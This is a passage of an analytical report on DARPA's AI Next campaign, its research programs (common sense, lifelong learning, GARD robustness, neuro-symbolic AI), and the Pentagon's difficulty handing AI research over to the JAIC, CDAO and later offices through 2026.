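Highnam said the short studies would help DARPA decide where to start its large third-wave programs. He also wanted to attract more people to the field. A graduate student could help write a proposal, get the money within three months and finish the work before the end of a one- or two-year degree.

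This was a sensible way to spend money under uncertainty, because the $45 million was only about 2 percent of the campaign's total and DARPA could drop a bad idea after 18 months without building a large program around it. The agency renewed AI Exploration in August 2019 and kept using it after AI Next had wound down.

### Common sense from infants and the web

DARPA launched Machine Common Sense in October 2018, a month after Walker's speech. Highnam told the Senate that without common sense, AI would remain a powerful but limited tool. To work with people in a war zone, for instance, a system would need a good idea of what each of them already knew, because people would soon switch off a system that interrupted them to state the obvious.

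The program tried two methods. The first was to build models that learn from experience, as young children do. DARPA took three areas of early knowledge from developmental psychology: objects (how things move and collide), places (how to find one's way) and agents (what other people are trying to do). Researchers would draw on published studies of children to set milestones for the models at three levels:

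- At the level of **prediction and expectation**, a model has to anticipate what will happen. Psychologists test this in infants by showing them something impossible, such as a ball that vanishes behind a screen, and checking whether they look at it for longer.
- At the level of **experience learning**, it has to learn from what it encounters.
- At the level of **problem solving**, it has to use what it knows to reach a goal.

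The second method was to build a store of common-sense knowledge by having software read the web. Researchers would add to it by hand and with crowdsourcing, and it would answer questions about text and images. DARPA planned to measure it with benchmarks from the Allen Institute for AI that represent what an average adult knows.

The tests for the two methods measure different things. A system could answer many questions about everyday life because it has read the answers, and still be unable to predict where a rolling ball will go. The infant tests are harder to pass from memory because the model has to respond to a scene. But they cover only a small part of common sense, and a system with the understanding of an 18-month-old would be a poor adviser in a war zone. The program was only five months old when Highnam testified, so he could describe its tests but not any scores.

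### Learning without forgetting

DARPA announced Lifelong Learning Machines in 2017 and later brought it into AI Next. The program targeted "catastrophic forgetting", in which a neural network trained on a second task can lose its ability to do the first. This happens because the new training changes many of the numerical weights that store what the network has already learned. Engineers can avoid it by retraining the network on everything at once, but that requires keeping all the old data and is too slow for a drone that meets a new kind of vehicle during a mission.

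DARPA paid some teams to build complete learning systems and their components, and asked others to study how living things learn and turn their findings into computer methods. The agency wanted systems that could improve while working, apply old skills to new situations and stay within built-in limits. The basic test for forgetting is to teach a system one task, then another, and check whether it can still do the first.

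The only result Highnam gave the Senate was that researchers had solved problems in building a self-reproducing neural network, which can output a copy of its own weights. This is an odd result to single out, because it shows that a network can hold information about itself, which might be useful for learning, but not that a network can learn a second task without losing the first.

### Defending against deceptive inputs

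DARPA's program on deceptive inputs, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), responded to the kind of attack Highnam had shown senators with his panda and stop sign examples. Turek, by then deputy director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, described the program in *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024), a transcript from the Washington think tank CSIS. GARD covered both noise added to sensor data and stickers on real objects, which could make a system overlook a tank or mistake it for a school bus.

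GARD's researchers created new defensive algorithms, some with researchers at Google, and released open-source tools. DARPA also gave tools to the Pentagon's central AI office, which could adapt them for military systems. Of the three programs, GARD therefore has the clearest record of producing something others could use.

Turek called the defenses state of the art but did not say how often attacks still got through. A commander would need that number, because the best available defense may still be weak. It would also have to be measured against attackers who knew about the defense and had tried to get around it.

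### The "valley of death"

Critics of Pentagon research most often complained that too little of it reached the troops. People in the technology industry call the gap between a working prototype and a widely used product the "valley of death". Cornillie saw little sign that AI Next would help the Pentagon cross it, and a DARPA spokesperson confirmed to Bloomberg Government that most of the $2 billion would go to basic and applied research.

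Amir Husain, the chief executive of the AI company SparkCognition, told Cornillie that the link between small projects and large-scale deployment "is broken". His company had earned about $795,000 from an Air Force prototype, with no clear next step. He called the Pentagon's procurement system a bigger threat to the country than Russia or China. Husain had an obvious interest in larger contracts, and he was talking mainly about the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, rather than DARPA. But Cornillie's figures support him. Only two of the dozens of companies that had worked with that unit had received multimillion-dollar production awards, and the Pentagon had canceled one of those awards after a competitor protested.

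AI Next doesn't deserve all the blame for this, because DARPA does early research and other offices are supposed to buy the results. The Pentagon's total budget for AI research and development was also due to rise from $1.4 billion in fiscal 2017 to about $1.9 billion in 2019, with most of the growth in later-stage work on prototypes and system development. The criticism does apply to the campaign's name and $2 billion price, which could give the impression that the armed forces would soon get new AI.

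### The end of the campaign

Stefanie Tompkins, by then DARPA's director, said in April 2022 that AI Next had been successful and was close to ending. C4ISRNET's *DARPA budget request seeks to bolster critical defense technologies* (2022) quoted her as saying that a "major top-down push" was no longer necessary because so many of the agency's programs now involved AI. Her phrase contrasts with Walker's description of DARPA as a bottom-up place. DARPA asked for $44 million less for AI in fiscal 2023 as several programs tapered off, and the National Science and Technology Council gave fiscal 2024 as the campaign's last year.

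C4ISRNET also reported that DARPA had invested about $2 billion through AI Next in four years. The budget figures for fiscal 2019 to 2022 add up to about $1.7 billion, and fiscal 2022 was only half over at the time of the report. DARPA may have been counting fiscal 2018 as well, or money it had planned but not yet spent. The total would have passed $2 billion during fiscal 2023.

DARPA's main evidence of success was the growing share of its programs that involved AI, which rose from about a third in 2018 to almost half in 2022 and around 70 percent by 2024. But machine learning was spreading through nearly every technical field in those years, and many of DARPA's researchers would have adopted it without a campaign. The share also doesn't show whether the programs met their goals. DARPA's two archived pages on AI Next are mostly about its aims. The only measured result on either page is for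 the analog processor, and Highnam had already reported it in March 2019.

### From AI Forward to AI Forge

DARPA's next initiative was AI Forward, which began with two workshops in summer 2023 for about 200 people from companies, universities and government. The initiative focused on trustworthy AI, with research on theory, engineering and teamwork between people and machines, according to DARPA's *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security*. Ideas from the workshops went into new rounds of AI Exploration. Turek described the goal as AI "that we can bet our lives on" without it being foolish to do so.

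DARPA also began working more closely with leading AI companies. For its AI Cyber Challenge, a prize competition to find and fix flaws in open-source software, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic gave competitors access to their models. Turek thought strong entries might combine language models with older programs that reason about code using explicit symbols and rules.

Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), which DARPA began funding in fiscal 2023, uses the same combination. In a neuro-symbolic system, a neural network might identify the vehicles in an image, while a set of written rules works out what they could be doing. The network can handle messy data, and people can check the rules. DARPA hypothesized that closely integrating first- and second-wave methods would produce systems that handle unfamiliar situations better and provide evidence that they are safe to trust.

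Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War*, by the defense analyst Vincent Carchidi, treats ANSR as a sign that DARPA doubted neural networks alone would be enough. The program's small budget makes it look more like a hedge than a judgment against neural networks. ANSR received $9.6 million in fiscal 2023, $14 million in 2024 and $19 million in 2025, with $4 million planned for 2026 as it moved to a different budget line and probably neared its end. Including the planned amount, that is about $47 million over four years, while DARPA had been spending more than $400 million on AI in a single year.

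On June 1, 2026, DARPA and the National Science Foundation announced AI Forge, which they run with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that works with AI companies. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) sets out 15 research challenges in three areas: making AI systems understandable to their operators, keeping them under human control, and protecting them from deliberate attack. University teams will lead the research, and the partners want AI companies to contribute models and computing power that universities lack.

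Explanation and resistance to attack were aims of AI Next in 2018, so DARPA evidently does not think that the campaign or the companies solved either problem. The three areas do not include Walker's hope for machines that adapt to new situations. The partners plan to revisit the challenges every six months because the field is changing fast, whereas AI Next kept the same five technical areas throughout.

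## Handing research to the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center

DARPA does not field or maintain what it invents, so AI Next could help the armed forces only if another organization took over the results, a handover the Pentagon calls "transition". Walker and Highnam hoped to pass much of the AI work to the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which had been established about ten weeks before Walker announced the campaign.

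### Thirty people and 511 projects

Deputy Secretary of Defense Patrick Shanahan ordered the JAIC's creation in June 2018 and put it under the Pentagon's chief information officer, Dana Deasy. He wanted it to get AI into use faster, spread what worked across the armed forces and coordinate the department's scattered AI projects. Its first director was Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan of the Air Force, who is no relation. General Shanahan had spent the previous two years running Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone video, and he said he had learned from it how hard it was to spread AI through the department.

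He testified beside Highnam on March 12, 2019, just over two months into the new job. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's transcript, he said the Pentagon had 511 projects focused mainly on AI in fiscal 2018, though the count varied depending on who made it. He could not yet tell whether they were all working "towards a common end". He had 30 people, on loan from the armed services and other parts of the department. He expected to have more than 50 within five months, but no permanent posts until fiscal 2020.

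The services were supposed to coordinate with the JAIC on any AI project that cost more than $15 million a year. Shanahan stressed that this did not give him control of their projects or money. He wanted them to use common tools, test their systems rigorously and share what they learned. Nine months after the center's creation, he told senators that the coordination was "not fully in place yet".

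The threshold also excluded small projects. Shanahan said a $200,000 university project might be exactly what the Pentagon needed, and that its leaders ought to know about it. To get a fuller picture, the JAIC had hired a team from the RAND Corporation, a research organization, in December 2018. By March the team had finished a first round of data collection across the department and was preparing to interview companies.

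Since Shanahan couldn't give the services orders, he tried to make the center useful to them. The Pentagon requested $268 million for the JAIC in fiscal 2020, and he planned to spend about $30 million of it on six to ten projects that the services and other parts of the department would run themselves. They would also get access to shared data, software and computing. The center's own first projects were to predict when H-60 helicopter parts would need maintenance and to help emergency crews respond to wildfires and hurricanes.

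### Where DARPA's work stops

DARPA reported to Griffin, the research and engineering chief, while the JAIC reported to Deasy. Shanahan described an exchange in which DARPA and the other research offices would tell the JAIC about new technology, and the JAIC would send back data, user feedback and lessons from the field.

The Pentagon's budget put the boundary between them in a fairly definite place. It divides research and development money into numbered stages:

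| Code | Stage | What it typically pays for |
|---|---|---|
| 6.1 | Basic research | Scientific knowledge with no particular product in mind |
| 6.2 | Applied research | Work toward a known military need |
| 6.3 | Advanced technology development | Building and testing experimental versions |
| 6.4 | Advanced component development and prototypes | Trying prototypes in realistic conditions |
| 6.5 | System development and demonstration | Engineering a product for production |
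| 6.6 | Management support | Test ranges, studies and staff |
| 6.7 | Operational system development | Upgrades to systems already in service |

DARPA's research programs belong to the first three stages. Separate accounts fund purchases and routine upkeep. After DARPA funds a successful experiment, another organization therefore has to pay for the next step.

The organization taking over the research has to request money well over a year in advance, often before anyone knows whether the research will work. If it waits for the result, the project may have no funding in the meantime, and the people who understand the technology will move to other jobs. This timing problem causes much of the "valley of death."

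DARPA tried to plan early for handing over its research. Highnam told the senators that program managers had to ask of any new idea "who cares, who benefits?" before the agency funded it, and that DARPA sought transition agreements with future users in the armed services and intelligence agencies. But a user with an agreement may still lack engineers who can maintain AI software. Highnam said he was "really happy" to have the JAIC take on the work from stage 6.4 onward, including engineering, deployment and upkeep. He expected this to make transitions "not simpler, but more straightforward".

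One of Highnam's written answers shows how much work could remain after the research. DARPA had met with the Pentagon's finance and information-systems agencies to see whether its AI components could help with office work. Highnam said the department would first have to pay for software that automated routine tasks, connected separate databases and recorded how employees handled unusual cases. He said it would have a good foundation for testing DARPA's components only after that. Such groundwork has little research interest, so DARPA had no strong reason to fund it, and each office that needed it had other things to buy.

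### What the March 2019 hearing showed

Senator Joni Ernst, who chaired the hearing, asked the witnesses how they coordinated their research. Shanahan said he and DARPA were in early talks about when a project would be ready to move to the JAIC. "We don't have programs identified yet," he added.

This was hardly a failure at the time, since Shanahan's staff was tiny and AI Next was only six months old. But the JAIC had already gone further with Michael Brown's Defense Innovation Unit. The unit would test commercial AI on a military problem, and the JAIC would spread it more widely if it worked. The two organizations were arranging a production contract that all the services could use.

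Brown's best example was a six-month trial of maintenance software from a supplier to the airline industry. Early results suggested that the software could reduce unscheduled maintenance by 28 percent across six subsystems of the E-3 Sentry, a radar aircraft. The product already had paying customers, and Brown's unit aimed to field its prototypes within two years. DARPA's research would be harder to hand over because it might not work at all.

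A Pentagon news story by Cronk, *DOD's Artificial Intelligence Initiatives Outlined Before Senate*, wrongly attributes some of the testimony to Walker. It lists him as DARPA's witness and quotes him on the $2 billion investment and the number of AI programs, but the official transcript shows that the witness was Highnam and the words are his. The hearing is therefore good evidence of what DARPA's leadership wanted from the JAIC, but the evidence for Walker's own view comes from a conference six months later.

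### Walker's proposal

On September 4, 2019, Walker told the Defense News Conference that the Pentagon needed to learn "AI engineering". DARPA could do the foundational research, he said, but "who's going to manage the data?" Someone would also have to update the data as it changed, and the algorithms to match. He wanted the JAIC to do this for the department and the services. C4ISRNET (2019) reported that he had already encouraged the center to take on the role and found its leaders "amenable".

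Highnam had similarly told the Senate that AI had no engineering discipline behind it, and in May he had told the Defense Writers Group that a lot of AI system engineering still had to be developed.

In written answers to the Senate, Shanahan said the JAIC would be a "central hub" for helping the services solve their data problems, with common standards and a shared library of data and models. Walker's proposal was more ambitious, because the center would manage the data and update the algorithms itself. It would have been permanently responsible for other organizations' systems, and it is hard to see how a few dozen people with no control over those organizations' budgets could have managed that. Walker was right that somebody had to do the upkeep, but his proposal also suited DARPA, which did not want to do it.

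### Why a working model goes out of date

A trained model reflects the conditions in which engineers collected its data. If those conditions change, its answers can get worse even if the software stays the same. Engineers call this data drift. It can happen without an attacker, unlike the errors caused by the altered panda and stop sign that Highnam showed the senators.

Suppose a model uses vibration readings to predict which helicopter parts are wearing out. The helicopters might move to a desert, where sand produces readings that were rare in the training data. Or the Army might install a new gearbox that vibrates more when healthy, so a reading that used to indicate wear no longer does. In the second case, more data from the old gearbox would not help, because it would train the model to mistake the new gearbox's normal vibration for wear.

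A model can also become less useful when only the number of worn parts changes. Suppose it flags 90 percent of worn parts and 5 percent of healthy ones. If 100 of 1,000 parts are worn, it flags 90 of them and 45 healthy parts, so two-thirds of its warnings are correct. If the Army then renews much of the fleet and only 20 parts are worn, the model flags 18 of them and 49 healthy parts, so only 27 percent of its warnings are correct. Its error rates haven't changed, but mechanics will find nothing wrong after almost three out of four warnings, and they may start to ignore them.

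The model's output doesn't show when this has happened, so somebody has to keep comparing its predictions with the condition of the parts that mechanics remove. That requires good records. Shanahan told the Senate that important entries in the military's maintenance data were often missing, wrong or not detailed enough, and that the services recorded related systems in different ways. The Navy thought limited bandwidth at sea explained some of the gaps. Even successful predictions are hard to check, because if a crew replaces a part early, nobody finds out when it would have failed.

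Once engineers detect drift, they have to collect and label new data, retrain the model, test it again and send it back to the units using it. They may have to repeat this for as long as the system is in service. Through Lifelong Learning Machines, DARPA was pursuing a way for machines to learn safely while in use. This might reduce the work, but people would still need to check what the machine had learned.

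This cycle fits badly with a budget that funds research, then development, then upkeep. Shanahan said the Pentagon's buying process was still designed mainly for physical weapons, while modern software needs continual refinement after deployment. At Project Maven, he had expected users to find the first algorithms inadequate and tell the developers what to fix. Much of what the Pentagon would call AI maintenance is therefore further development, so Walker's question about who would do it also concerned who would fund it.

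### The JAIC's successor

In December 2021 Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks ordered the creation of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) to succeed the JAIC. The new office reported directly to her, and she aligned the department's chief data officer with it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). Putting data and AI together under a more senior official was a step toward what Walker had proposed.

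By 2024 the CDAO was doing part of the job he had described. Navy Captain Xavier Lugo, one of its division chiefs, explained its data-labeling service at an event recorded in CSIS's *Scaling AI-enabled Capabilities at the DOD* (2024). Military program offices had been buying labeling, such as marking what is in an image so that a model can learn to recognize it, separately, with tools that didn't work together and contracts that sometimes left them unable to share the data. The CDAO now offered it centrally and could move capacity between projects as their needs changed.

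Three projects that had started at the JAIC were using the service while they moved to permanent homes. Smart Sensor went to the Marine Corps, Maritime Object Detection to the Coast Guard and Harbinger to the Navy. The Army's Project Linchpin also joined, and Lugo said joining let the project start labeling 18 months to two years ahead of schedule.

Using the service was voluntary, but users had to share their data with others. The program offices still built the models and integrated them into weapons. Walker had wanted a larger role for the JAIC, but this one was probably more realistic, because a program office knows its own sensors and weapons better than a central staff could.

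Lugo traced the three projects to the JAIC and did not connect them with DARPA. DARPA's GARD tools reached the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) after the JAIC had ceased to exist.

### Under the same chief as DARPA

On August 14, 2025, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved the CDAO, the Pentagon's main AI office, under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who also oversees DARPA. DARPA and the Pentagon's main AI office did not share a boss when Walker was director. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Feinberg gave Michael 60 days to write an AI strategy and 120 days to recommend what to do with two widely used data systems, Advana and the Maven Smart System.

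Supporters said the move would help bring AI from the laboratory to the battlefield. Shanahan, by then retired, thought it signaled to the armed forces that AI "isn't a priority". The Congressional Research Service, which advises lawmakers, called it "an effective demotion". The service also noted that defense officials had reportedly complained that the Defense Innovation Unit lost influence when it reported to the research chief, and that Congress had later ordered the unit's director to report directly to the secretary of defense.

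Sharing a boss should make it easier for DARPA and the AI office to agree on what DARPA will hand over and when. It helps less with the next handover, from the AI office to the military services, which have their own budgets and priorities. Reporting directly to the deputy secretary was probably more useful there, because the deputy secretary has authority over the services and Michael does not.

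Hegseth later put the Defense Innovation Unit and the Strategic Capabilities Office under Michael's direction, in addition to DARPA and the CDAO, according to the Department of War's *Overhaul of the DoW's Innovation Ecosystem*.

On November 13, 2026, the department renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office (Newsroom America, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026), after President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". According to the announcement, existing programs would continue. It mentioned no new chain of command, so the office presumably still sits beside DARPA under Michael.

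Staffing is still a weakness in the Pentagon's management of AI. The Government Accountability Office found that the office chosen in 2022 to oversee the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*).

Outsiders also now have more trouble finding out who is responsible for a particular system. The Super Intelligence Office runs the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's flagship AI software for intelligence and command, built by Palantir. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the office's website now lists only its top two officials and that spokespeople would not confirm who was running Maven. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official, told her that this "isn't a minor detail".
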